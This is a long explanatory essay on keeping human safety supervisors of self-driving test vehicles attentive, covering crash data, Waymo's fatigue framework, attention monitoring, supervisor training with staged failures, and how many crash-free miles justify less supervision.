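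Tesla later allowed the descriptions to be published, and they show that a remote operator was driving in at least two crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that in July 2025 a monitor asked for help, and the remote operator took over, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote operator drove into a temporary construction barricade at about 9 mph. Both cars had a monitor at the wheel and no passengers. As in the Waymo motorcycle collision described earlier, a person who had taken over from the automation was in control. Two crashes in 800,000 miles is 2.5 per million miles, more than the invented developer allowed for crashes of every kind.

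Public records still don't include how many crashes the monitors prevented. Ten reported crashes could mean that the monitors did a difficult job well, catching 990 failures and missing ten, or that they were useless, because the cars failed only ten times and the monitors missed every failure.

### Looking for a valley in the crash records

None of these data sets shows the valley that Koopman and Osyk describe. Tesla's monitored cars had 18 crashes per million miles up to November 2025 and about 17 per million from then until mid-January. The second figure is based on only five crashes, so the true rate could have doubled or fallen by two-thirds.

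A rise in the crash rate would also be hard to interpret. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical commentary from November, argues that the latest federal reports show robotaxi crashes growing faster than miles. An outside observer would see this pattern if there were a valley. But Tesla had by then taken the monitors out of some cars. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company claimed that many miles without monitors as early as July. If the rate rose, the cause could be less attentive monitors, missing monitors, or worse software.

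The roads may also change, because developers tend to send their software to busier streets as they gain confidence in it, and any car would crash more often there. Among Tesla owners using the supervised consumer system, the share of miles driven off motorways rose from 36% in the company's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report, according to Motorhead. These are ordinary drivers, but a test fleet that moved into city traffic could also see its failure and crash rates rise without any change in the software or the supervisors.

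Other drivers cause many of the crashes. Between September 2016 and March 2018, before the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode. The NTSB found that another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, 25 times from behind. A supervisor can do little to prevent another car from hitting the test car at a red light. The automation may still be partly at fault in some of these crashes, for instance if it braked when no human driver would have, but counting who hit whom cannot identify them. The test car struck something in only two of the 37 cases. It hit a bent bollard in one, and in the other the supervisor swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

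Crashes caused by others can alone hide a valley. In the invented example with the steep miss rates, crashes from missed failures rose from two to ten per million miles. If other drivers add 16 crashes per million miles throughout, about the same proportion as in Uber's record, the total rises from 18 to 26. Over a million miles at each stage, that difference could easily be chance, even though the crashes that supervision is meant to prevent had become five times as frequent. A flat crash rate, such as California's, is therefore weak evidence against a valley.

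## Keeping supervisors attentive as the automation improves

Developers cannot tell from crash and disengagement records how many failures their supervisors miss, but they can take measures that should make misses rarer. Waymo's 2022 fatigue framework describes one approach in detail. It draws on Google's early freeway trial, in which some employees fell asleep at the wheel for extended periods, according to Favaro and colleagues. The framework deals mainly with tiredness that people cannot help. Developers also need measures against phone use and against the trust that supervisors develop in a car that has worked well for months.

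### A working day under Waymo's framework

The framework's twenty measures are meant to prevent, monitor and mitigate fatigue. Prevention starts before the shift, with specialists learning how sleep habits affect them and how to recognise fatigue. If their start time has to change from one day to the next, their employer moves it later, for example by two hours, because moving it earlier disrupts sleep more. Whenever specialists begin or resume supervising, they rate their sleepiness over the last five minutes on a nine-point scale. Anyone who reports 6 ("some signs of sleepiness") or more should consider a break and then rate their sleepiness again.

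During the drive, a camera tracks the specialist's eyes and head. If it detects fatigue or distraction, the system may sound a tone, vibrate the seat and flash a light. It also sends the video to several remote raters, who independently rate the specialist's drowsiness on a five-level scale. Closing the eyes for two seconds or more is a sign of the second-highest level, and a car at 40 mph travels 36 metres in two seconds. The raters also check every specialist periodically, and nobody tells them which videos the camera has flagged, so the alarm cannot influence their judgement.

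When a specialist is clearly tired, a manager can suggest a break, exercise, a conversation or different music, or send someone to retrieve the specialist and the car. The employer can also give tired specialists work off the road, so they have less reason to hide their fatigue.

Favaro and her colleagues present these measures as recommendations, some of them for the contractors who employ Waymo's specialists, so the framework does not show what any crew does in 2026. They give no figures for how much each measure helps, and they acknowledge that most of the research behind the measures was about other tasks.

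### Two people in the car

A second crew member can watch the road, take over the note-taking, and make the first embarrassed to pick up a phone. But Waymo found that a second person alone did not guard against fatigue well enough. The second person has trouble seeing the supervisor's face from the passenger seat, especially while doing another job. Crew members were too proud to look tired in front of a colleague and reluctant to report one they liked. They timed their breaks to suit each other, and some stopped checking themselves for fatigue because they assumed their partner would speak up. Partners with nothing to do but watch the supervisor also struggled to stay alert.

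It therefore seems better to have the second person watch the road and a camera watch for signs of drowsiness. Even then, a spoken warning often comes too late. In the earlier example of the broken-down van, a surprised supervisor had at most 0.7 seconds to notice the problem. If a colleague needs half a second to shout, little or none of that time is left. A second brake pedal, like a driving instructor's, would help more in such cases, although the second person could also brake needlessly.

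The main cost of adding a second person is wages. Suppose a second person cuts misses to a fifth at every stage in the invented example with steep miss rates. At 200 miles a shift, adding that person requires 5,000 extra shifts per million miles.

| Failures per million miles | Crashes prevented per million miles | Extra shifts per crash prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3,125 |
| 100 | 8 | 625 |
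| 10 | 4 | 1,250 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 6,250 |

The second person helps most midway through the automation's improvement, when Koopman and Osyk want supervision to be strictest. Early on, the supervisor already catches nearly every failure, and later there are few failures left to catch. A fivefold reduction is optimistic, because both people get bored on the same quiet roads and have trouble seeing the same pedestrians in the dark.

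Waymo's framework starts new specialists in pairs and lets them work alone on certain software releases once they qualify. This makes sense because skill grows with practice, but so does trust in the automation, so experience alone is a poor reason to remove the second person. The Tempe supervisor was working alone on a loop she knew well.

### Breaks, rotation and fatigue checks

In Google's freeway trial, 66% of sessions longer than half an hour contained incautious behaviour, compared with 11% of those under 15 minutes. Longer sessions offer more opportunities to misbehave, which explains part of the difference. But if every quarter of an hour carried the same 11% chance, a session would have to last about two hours and twenty minutes to reach 66%. Unless the long sessions lasted about that long, the employees' behaviour probably got worse as a session went on.

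*Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues, 2021) compared supervising with driving. In three experiments at NASA, 59 people who slept about six hours a night drove a simulated car and supervised a simulated self-driving one, for about 48 minutes each and in random order. The team counted slow rolling eye movements, a sign that a person is beginning to fall asleep. People averaged 14.5 while supervising and 5.0 while driving in the first experiment, and 6.9 while supervising and 0.8 while driving in the second.

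After supervising, these two groups rated their sleepiness at 6.9 and 6.6 on average, on the same scale that Waymo uses. In under an hour, the average participant had passed Waymo's threshold for considering a break. The participants were not professional supervisors. They also never had to intervene, so their task was more like supervising a mature vehicle than an immature one. Still, the two hours that Uber allowed between breaks after the Tempe crash seem long.

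Shorter stints reduce test miles, since a ten-minute break after every half-hour of supervision takes up a quarter of the shift. Alternating supervision with manual driving, such as mapping trips, would lose less work, and the NASA results suggest it would keep people more awake.

The same experiments show a weakness in checking people only before a shift. Participants in the second experiment showed almost no signs of falling asleep while they drove, so a supervisor who felt fine on the way to work might still nod off once the car takes over. In Axios' 2022 article *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?*, Favaro recommends self-assessments before, during and after the shift.

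Self-assessment depends on people noticing their own fatigue and reporting it honestly, so Waymo's framework keeps these ratings out of performance reviews. A reaction test is harder to fake. *Psychomotor Vigilance Testing for Persons Tasked with Monitoring Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a patent application that the framework lists, describes a test in which a person repeatedly lifts a finger from a device. A model trained on that person's earlier tests then helps estimate the risk of a fatigue event. A personal baseline makes sense because reaction times differ among healthy people. After manual driving, one NASA group averaged 302 milliseconds and another 273.

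A rested supervisor can still trust the car too much. The Volvo employees who watched an obstacle approach and crashed into it had supervised for only half an hour, so rest and fatigue checks would probably not have helped them.

### Cameras, phones and recordings

A camera can check for closed eyes and long glances away from the road throughout a shift, which no colleague can do, but it works less well when it cannot record the eyes clearly. In a study of Tesla drivers described below, people coding ordinary cabin video could not tell where drivers were looking in about a third of the episodes, partly because of darkness and sunglasses. Infrared cameras reduce this problem.

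Besides watching the road, the supervisor has to look at the right things on it. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, tried to score this in Sydney. Seven people took turns as safety drivers over a total of 25 laps. An infrared camera recorded which way each person's head was turned, while the car's cameras and lidar located nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Software then calculated the share of these that the person had faced at one busy T-junction. Objects within a narrow central field counted fully, and those just outside it counted half. A clustering algorithm sorted the laps into 15 with "regular" attention and 10 with "low" attention.

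All seven drivers scored "regular" on their first lap. Four scored "low" on the second and three on the third, and only two stayed "regular" throughout. Gerling Konrad and colleagues attribute the decline to growing confidence in the vehicle. But the drivers were also learning the junction, and someone who already knows where the parked cars are has less reason to turn towards them. The system tracked head movements, not eye movements, and the algorithm split the laps by how they differed from each other. Nobody tested whether drivers with low scores would have missed a hazard.

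The score has a more serious limitation as a guide to the miss rate, because it covers only objects that the car has detected. If the car overlooks a cyclist, the score is the same whether or not the supervisor sees her, although this is when supervision matters most. The method would suit failures like Uber's in Tempe, where the automation detected the pedestrian early enough but misjudged her path. A system that matched objects to the supervisor's gaze could have warned that nobody was looking at her. It would need a longer range than the one in Sydney, which counted objects up to 15 metres ahead, a distance that a car at 40 mph covers in less than a second.

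Preventing phone use takes simpler technology. Waymo's framework bans supervisors from using personal devices while operating the vehicle and restricts what work devices can do. A ban costs almost nothing, but Uber's ban did not keep its supervisors off their phones. A developer could collect supervisors' personal phones before each shift and provide a work device for emergencies.

Reviewing recordings need not take long. A manager who checked ten random moments of driving from the Tempe supervisor's last trip, when she was looking down 34% of the time, would have had a 98% chance of seeing her look down at least once, and on average would have seen it in three or four of them. One downward glance proves little, but three or four in ten would justify watching the whole recording. Reviewing recordings later can change habits and deter misuse, but only live monitoring can interrupt inattention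 as it happens, and it requires staff whenever the fleet is driving.

### Did Tesla drivers learn to pay attention?

A car can remind its supervisor to pay attention when a camera or sensor detects inattention. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied how people adapt to such reminders. Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT followed 14 ordinary drivers, all new to partial automation, as they used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. Autopilot measured attention by whether drivers applied a slight turning force to the steering wheel. If they didn't, it showed a message and a flashing light. If they still did not respond, it beeped, and finally it sounded a continuous tone, slowed the car and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

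| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stopped at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |

The drivers learned to respond before the reminders became unpleasant, but not to avoid triggering them. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel in the periods around first-stage reminders rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent looking off the road rose by nine. They also took their hands away about a second sooner after a reminder ended than they had before. Many stopped the reminder by turning a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, and some nudged the steering wheel with a knee.

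So the drivers mostly learned to satisfy the sensor. But very long lapses became rarer, which is a benefit. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, though one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 in total. Mueller and colleagues analysed only the seconds around reminders, so they could not say whether the drivers became less attentive over whole trips.

The reminders also drew attention away from the road. Drivers looked at the road and mirrors 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder, but only 56% during it, because they looked at the screen. Sounds and seat vibrations avoid this problem. The reminders also escalated too slowly for a test vehicle. In sequences that escalated, the first two stages lasted about 16 seconds on average, compared with about five seconds for the Tempe supervisor's last look down. A car at 40 mph travels about 290 metres in 16 seconds.

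Slowing or stopping the car when the supervisor does not respond is a useful last resort, but the unfinished software that the supervisor is there to correct has to steer the car as it slows. A car stopped in a traffic lane is also a hazard. Unlike a car maker, a developer can add a consequence for the supervisor by ending the test run and having a manager call.

Supervisors also need an alert when they have taken control without noticing. If a supervisor's foot taps the accelerator as the car hits a pothole, the automation may switch off, leaving nobody driving. Waymo's framework adds a second alert if the supervisor does nothing after the first.

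### Giving the supervisor a second task

Bored supervisors find their own distractions, so it may be safer to give them something useful to do, such as annotating events for engineers, who need the notes anyway. But typing notes on a tablet, as Uber's supervisors did, takes their eyes off the road, and a touchscreen task slowed drivers' responses in the silent-failure experiment described earlier.

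Waymo's framework lets specialists comment aloud on the drive and label what they see. If they have not interacted with the car for some time or distance, they may hear a question about the driving conditions, which they answer by pressing a button on the steering wheel. The interval can vary so that experienced specialists cannot predict the next question. Missing a question may trigger another, and a second miss can prompt an alert, a break or a call from support staff. Specialists who have recently missed questions hear them more often. They must be free to ignore any question when they need to attend to traffic.

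As the automation improves, specialists take over less often, so the gaps between interactions grow and the system asks more questions. The measure therefore automatically becomes stricter as failures become rarer, much as Koopman and Osyk recommend. But according to Favaro and colleagues, earlier research found that the gain in alertness was short-lived.

A task that directs attention outside the car seems safest. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) describes a test-track experiment in which a conversational agent tried to counter this kind of fatigue by spending two minutes asking drivers to observe and comment on the road and their surroundings. The participants stood in for users of a car that may prompt them to take over, whereas a test supervisor may get no prompt and has to notice the failure unaided. An overly absorbing conversation could make that harder.

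Music is cheaper, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the third NASA experiment, people listened to their own playlists and had no more lapses on a reaction test after supervising than after driving. But they averaged 5.8 slow eye movements while supervising and 0.8 while driving, so music did not keep them fully awake.

### When to step up the measures

Rest, fatigue checks and phone bans are worthwhile at every stage, because a tired or distracted supervisor is dangerous however often the car fails. As failures become rarer, supervisors also need a second person, closer gaze monitoring, more frequent review of recordings and more questions during the drive to replace the stimulation and feedback that failures used to provide.

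Favaro and colleagues note that published practices for road testing suggest test drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training than drivers of early ones. They warn against applying the same reasoning to fatigue and complacency, since a more capable vehicle gives its driver less to do.

A developer should strengthen supervision when a release removes the most frequent faults, without waiting for evidence that supervisors' attention has slipped. After that, the response should depend on what is going wrong.

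| Signal | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missed questions or long eye closures | Fatigue | Shorter stints, more breaks, work off the road |
| Longer or more frequent glances away | Distraction | Live monitoring, a second person |
| Eyes on the road, but later interventions | Too much trust in the car | Practice with failures, clearer rules on when to take over |

Engineers can find late interventions by replaying each takeover and calculating how much time was left to prevent a crash. Even harmless takeovers can be informative if supervisors start leaving themselves less time in similar situations. In the earlier invented example, supervisors took over 298 times per million miles, so 100 supervisors each covering 200 miles a day would produce about six takeovers a day. That is enough to spot a trend across the fleet within weeks, but each supervisor would take over only about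 once in 17 shifts. If managers use the results to punish individuals, supervisors will protect themselves by taking over too early, which also causes crashes.

Questions during the drive produce data on individual supervisors much faster than real failures, which may be weeks apart. Suppose a supervisor gets 30 questions a shift, or 150 a week. If she goes from missing 2% to missing 10%, she misses 15 a week instead of three, and her manager can step in within days.

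But a supervisor who answers every question may still miss a failure. The questions come several times an hour, so she expects them, and people detect frequent signals better than rare ones. Her answers show that she is awake, but not whether she would brake when a car that has stopped at 999 stop signs approaches the next one too fast. The Volvo experiments showed that gaze data have a similar limitation. A developer could therefore adopt all twenty of Waymo's measures, see good results on each, and still not know how often its supervisors miss failures. To estimate that rate without waiting for crashes, the developer has to stage failures safely and count how many the supervisors correct in time.

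## Training supervisors for failures they rarely see

Supervising a test vehicle that fails every day is good training. The supervisor learns what each kind of failure looks like, practises taking over and sees whether he acted in time. As the vehicle improves, he gets less of this practice. Suppose it fails once in 10,000 miles, the second rate in the invented example, and he supervises 500 miles a week. He will then see a failure about once every 20 weeks, or 2.6 times a year. If failures occur at random, about seven supervisors in a hundred will go a year without seeing one.

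Supervisors who rarely see a failure keep learning that they don't need to act. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that this may make drivers less likely to respond to actual hazards. A developer who wants supervisors to stay in practice therefore has to stage failures where missing one hurts nobody.

### What the industry's guidance asks for

The main guidance is SAE International's J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020). The first version, from 2015, largely left out supervisors, according to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*. SAE revised it in 2019, after the Tempe crash, and again in December 2020, the revision it still lists. The 2020 text incorporated much of an earlier industry document, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test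 Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), which describes the training step by step.

Under the consortium's scheme, candidates need at least three years' driving experience and no serious violations in the past three years. Recruiters look for people who like new technology but expect it to fail. Training starts in the classroom and moves to a closed course, where trainees drive manually and practise evasive manoeuvres. They must pass a written exam and a driving test before continuing.

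Trainees then study the strengths and weaknesses of each sensor to learn when to trust the car less. Back on the closed course, they first see the automation handle scripted scenes with known outcomes. They then face situations it cannot handle and drives in which part of the system is degraded. Simulators can cover scenarios that might injure someone, although they reproduce the feel of driving poorly. After another written test and another assessment on the closed course, trainees go onto public roads, where experienced staff check their skills in increasingly complex traffic. SAE International (2020) also advises pairing novices with experienced testers.

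The consortium also suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving as a baseline, adjusted for the roads, the maturity of the automation and how rested the supervisor is. It acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for supervisors and cites American rules for other work, such as eight or nine hours of flight time for pilots and ten or eleven hours of driving for bus and lorry drivers. Those limits are at least twice the four hours at the wheel that Uber allowed after the Tempe crash.

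The consortium recommends at least two people in the vehicle during early-stage testing, which differs from what Koopman and Osyk's argument implies about crew size. But the consortium also warns that supervisors have to stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer. In the invented example, a second person prevented the most crashes when the automation was midway through improving.

BSI, Britain's national standards body, published comparable guidance in 2021 as PAS 1884, *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling guide*. It covers the selection, training and monitoring of supervisors on public and private roads. Unlike J3018, it includes supervisors outside the vehicle. SAE left them out in 2020 because too little was known about remote supervision to offer even preliminary guidance.

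### Does the training work?

Koopman thinks every developer should follow J3018, but in *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024) he calls it "a bit light" on measuring whether the supervisor reduces risk. He thinks it implicitly assumes that training will make road testing acceptably safe, and he wants developers to also monitor how effective their supervisors are. He also wants the takeover controls to meet ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, because even a well-trained supervisor can't take over if they fail.

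Training did not keep the Tempe supervisor's eyes on the road. J3018's scope also supports the criticism, because it excludes collecting data on supervisors' performance. SAE International says collecting such data raises legal and risk-management issues such as privacy. These issues call for care, but a developer without the data cannot tell whether its training works. The consortium's document goes a little further, telling companies to review their training at least once a year, including how trainees behave afterwards and what results follow, and to check that the qualifying tests still match the job. It does not specify what result would show that the training had failed.

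Outside audits don't prove that training works either. In 2021 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the developer Argo AI's procedures for selecting, training and overseeing test drivers, according to the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its procedures even if they have little effect on how often drivers miss failures.

The newest addition, SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (July 2026), lets individual supervisors earn a certificate by passing an examination with an approved examiner. In DVIDS's *Standardized professional driver certification a reality thanks in part to ATC engineer*, an engineer at a US Army test centre described the planned certificate and stressed that supervisors need to understand their own mental state and their ability to stay focused. The certificate partly answers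 Koopman, since a developer can use it to find out whether a recruit has the necessary skills. But the supervisor's difficulty is concentrating after months in which nothing has happened, and an examination doesn't test this because people concentrate while taking one.

### What ten practice failures a month change

The consortium recommends refresher training in controlled settings so that supervisors can practise skills they rarely use on public roads, including responding to deliberately introduced faults. Suppose the supervisor who meets a real failure every 20 weeks also has one simulator session a month, with ten failures in each session. Suppose too that the automation has five kinds of failure, all equally common on the road and in the simulator.

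| | Road only | Road and simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Failures handled per year | 2.6 | about 123 |
| Average time since the last failure of any kind | 20 weeks | about 2 weeks |
| Average time since the last failure of one particular kind | 100 weeks | about 2 weeks |

The last row matters most if each kind of failure needs its own response, such as steering for one and braking for another. Without the simulator, a supervisor who has to override a sudden swerve will have last done so nearly two years earlier, on average. If the software then becomes ten times better, real failures will come almost four years apart, while the simulator will still provide ten simulated ones a month.

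The developer can base these failures on real ones. A hundred such supervisors would together see about five real failures a week, or more than 20 a month, and engineers could recreate ten of those for all the supervisors to practice on in the next session.

Ten failures would fit into a half-hour session, since Louw and colleagues' simulator produced one every one to three minutes. At that pace, though, supervisors know another failure is coming. They practise getting their hands to the wheel and choosing a response, but not noticing a failure after weeks of smooth driving. A developer could save one of the ten for another day and introduce it unannounced late in a long, quiet drive. Some of these drives should contain no failure, or supervisors will learn to expect one before the end.

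A closed track is better than a simulator for training supervisors on failures they notice through the car's movement, which a simulator may not reproduce. However, supervisors on a track know that the inflatable target cars are empty, so they may not react as they would in real traffic.

Ten failures are also too few to judge one person. A supervisor who misses 10% of failures has a 35% chance of catching all ten. A month of sessions across a hundred supervisors provides 1,000 failures, enough to tell a miss rate of 10% from one of 2%. However, this is the rate at which supervisors miss failures when they know they are in training.

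### Whether practice restores detection

A supervisor also has to notice the failure, and people get worse at this as failures become rarer, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection of rare targets was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. The bursts also increased false alarms, which in a test vehicle would mean more needless interventions.

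Wolfe's group later tested the idea on newly trained airport screeners. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that these screeners miss rare targets too. They went through five sets of images, and banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth, where they were common. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners found a larger share of the objects in that set and kept some of this advantage when the objects became rare again.

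Planted targets can also be spread through a task. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, 25 of which contained a T. Some students also saw 50 extra images in one burst, half of them with a T. Others saw 50 extra images scattered through the task, all with a T. Students received feedback only on the added images. Both methods improved detection of the original 25 targets by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed rare.

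In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how many of the planted targets matched it. Planting targets did little or nothing to help students find a letter that was never planted. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because planted targets drew people's gaze towards things that looked like them, rather than making people search more thoroughly.

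Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, which inserts fake guns and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners learn immediately when a threat they have spotted is fake, and those who fall below a monthly standard have to retrain. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, but the performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot easily check the size of the benefit. In medicine, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people check each case.

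For a test vehicle, these results favour practising on the failures that the current software produces. *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, by McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, supports this. Over five sessions of looking for knives in X-rayed bags, people became better at recognising knives but no better at scanning the bags. Similarly, in a driving-simulator study that Kosovicheva and colleagues cite, people reported every bus and motorcycle they saw, and were slower to spot whichever was rare. A developer also cannot rely on the worst failures to stand out. Song and Wolfe (2024) found in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* that drivers miss even very dangerous hazards more often when these are rare.

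A burst of failures in a simulator is much less certain to make anyone more watchful on the road. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* attributes the benefit of bursts to people's expectations. When feedback comes only during the burst, people use the burst to judge how common targets are, and keep expecting more of them afterwards. A supervisor knows that simulator failures are staged and that real ones are rare, so a busy session may not change what he expects on the road.

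Kosovicheva and her colleagues' clip experiments roughly test this. Every session began with 40 practice clips, half of them showing a hazard, with feedback after each. The researchers then told people in the rare-hazard sessions that hazards would be relatively rare. When hazards were rarest, people still missed more than half of them, despite having seen about 20 just before. No group went without practice, so the practice may have helped somewhat, but it did not remove the problem. Monthly sessions should keep supervisors skilled at responding to failures, but a developer shouldn't reduce other measures on the assumption that the sessions also keep supervisors watchful.

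### Why developers should not plant faults on public roads

Planting faults on public roads would avoid this difficulty, because supervisors could not tell them from real ones, but the consortium says tests with deliberate faults should never take place there.

Planting a failure to brake is more dangerous than showing an airport screener an artificial gun, because the car really will not brake if the supervisor misses the fault, while the screener's bag contains no gun. In the invented example, ten planted faults a month would raise the failure rate from 100 to about 4,700 per million miles. At the example's 10% miss rate, crashes would rise from ten to about 470 per million miles. Even if all this practice cut the miss rate to 0.2%, the best in the example, there would still be about nine crashes per million miles, hardly fewer than with no planted faults.

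The developer could program the car to correct a staged failure if the supervisor did nothing. But the correction would have to work every time in real traffic, and late, hard braking endangers anyone behind the car. Supervisors who knew about this backup might also hesitate during a real failure to see whether it was a test.

Harmless signals, such as the spoken questions in Waymo's framework, are safe to plant on the road. But they are nothing like real failures, so if the results with letters carry over to driving, these signals will do little to improve detection.

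### Briefings for each software release

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium asks managers to brief crews at least daily, and before every trip if the software changes often. The briefing covers what has changed since the crew's last test, the automation's known limitations, the route and the weather. After the trip, the crew reports anything unusual and records every unplanned intervention. Briefings for later shifts include any limitations the crew found.

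A general reminder to be careful probably does little, since warning people about the low-prevalence effect did not significantly reduce it in the clip experiments. Specific information looks more useful, since DeGuzman's drivers took over sooner when their training had prepared them for a failure. In a good briefing, a trainer might therefore tell supervisors that the new version sometimes fails to yield to oncoming motorcycles at unprotected left turns, and that they should brake as soon as the car creeps forward, which is the first sign.

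Supervisors also need to know which improvements engineers have confirmed and which they only expect. If supervisors hear that a release fixes missed stop signs, they may stop watching for them before anyone knows whether the fix works. A briefing can also go out of date if an engineer retunes the software while the vehicle is moving. SAE International would allow such retuning only after a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable.

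Briefings cannot cover failures that nobody has seen yet. As engineers fix the known failures, the briefing's list of them gets shorter, which may make supervisors think there is little left to watch for. Including the number of miles the new version has driven would help, because a version with no known faults after 2,000 miles has barely been tested.

### Manual driving and requalification

Supervisors who do little manual driving at work also need regular practice to keep their ordinary driving skills. The consortium's refresher courses include defensive driving and evasive manoeuvres on a closed track, since everyday driving seldom requires an emergency swerve. The consortium also wants supervisors to be re-evaluated periodically on their driving skills and their knowledge of the current hardware and software.

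Companies should define retraining for people who have broken a rule, done badly in a performance review or been away from testing for a long time. The consortium lets each company decide how long an absence requires retraining. A fixed number of weeks is simple, but the number of software releases missed may be a better guide. Someone who returns after two months and six releases knows how to drive the car but may expect failures that no longer occur, and has never practised handling the new ones. Before their first shift back, they should have a briefing and a simulator session based on the current software's failures.

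After a supervisor misses an intervention, the developer should take him off the road and find out why. If he was looking at a phone, more practice with failures will not help. If he was watching but responded too late, engineers can recreate the event in the simulator and test other supervisors on it without warning. If most of them respond in time, the first supervisor needs retraining. If most of them also miss it, the developer has to fix the software or keep the car away from the situations that cause the failure.

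## What evidence would justify less supervision

A developer can safely withdraw the supervisor once the automation alone meets the safety target and there is enough evidence to be confident that it does. In the invented example, the target was two crashes per million miles, and the vehicle could meet it unsupervised when its failure rate fell to one per million miles. But a developer has to estimate the true failure rate from limited driving. An unsupervised vehicle that fails 20 times per million miles still has a 37% chance of covering its first 50,000 miles without a crash.

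Smaller steps, such as removing the second crew member, can come earlier than full withdrawal of supervision, but they require the developer to know more. Full withdrawal depends only on the failure rate, while these steps also depend on the share of failures that a lone supervisor would miss.

### How many crash-free miles are enough

Suppose a fleet's crashes happen at random, at a constant rate of r per million miles. Its chance of driving n million miles without a crash is e^(−r × n), which falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. A fleet with a crash rate of r or higher therefore has at most about a 5% chance of driving 3/r million miles without a crash. If a fleet does so, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its rate is below r. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) gives the same rule of thumb.

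For a target of two crashes per million miles, the fleet needs 3/2, or 1.5, million crash-free miles. A hundred cars that each drive 200 miles a day would cover that in 75 days. Deaths are much rarer, at about 1.09 per 100 million miles for American drivers in 2013, so showing that a vehicle does no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. That would take about 30 years at the 9 million miles a year that all permit holders together drove in California. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

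A vehicle that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail this test. It has to do much better than the target to have a good chance of passing.

| True crashes per million miles | Chance of 1.5 million crash-free miles |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 86% |

A vehicle that crashes once may still be safe, but one crash raises the distance needed to about 2.4 million miles, and two raise it to about 3.1 million.

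A larger fleet would collect miles faster, but a developer can't justify putting that fleet on the road with miles that only it could drive. Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes an email exchange about another RAND figure, the 8.8 billion miles it would take to estimate the death rate to within about 20%. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 400 years. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called that calculation silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would need only 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini of City St George's, University of London, replied that RAND was asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place.

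### Why supervised miles mislead

These calculations apply to a vehicle driving without a supervisor. If supervisors miss 10% of failures, the fleet crashes a tenth as often as it would without them (leaving aside crashes that supervisors cause). After 1.5 million supervised miles without a crash, the developer can be 95% confident that the supervised crash rate is below two per million miles, but the same cars could still crash up to 20 times per million miles without supervisors.

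Suppose supervisors miss 10% of the automation's failures, and each missed failure causes a crash. To show from crashes alone that the automation fails less than twice per million miles, the developer would have to show that the crash rate under supervision is below 0.2 per million miles, which takes 15 million crash-free miles at 95% confidence. If supervisors miss only 2% of failures, it takes 75 million. Better supervision therefore makes testing safer but makes the crash record less informative about the automation. The developer can't reliably correct for this because it doesn't know the miss rate either.

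Supervised driving also gives little evidence about situations that arise only when nobody is there to help. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) gives the example of a system failure that a driverless car must handle with its own fallback manoeuvre, such as pulling over. If the supervisor takes the wheel whenever a sensor breaks, the test miles will not show whether the car could have stopped safely.

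A better approach is to count the failures that supervisors caught as well as those they missed. If the developer treats every necessary takeover as a crash the car would have had, it can estimate the failure rate directly from the total, and 1.5 million miles without a crash or a necessary takeover is again enough. However, it is hard to decide which takeovers were necessary.

### Simulating what would have happened

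Suppose a supervisor brakes for a cyclist who is drifting into the test car's lane. To find out whether he needed to, engineers run a counterfactual simulation. They load the recording into a simulator, remove his braking and let the software continue driving from that moment. They then check for a collision and, if there is one, estimate how severe it would have been.

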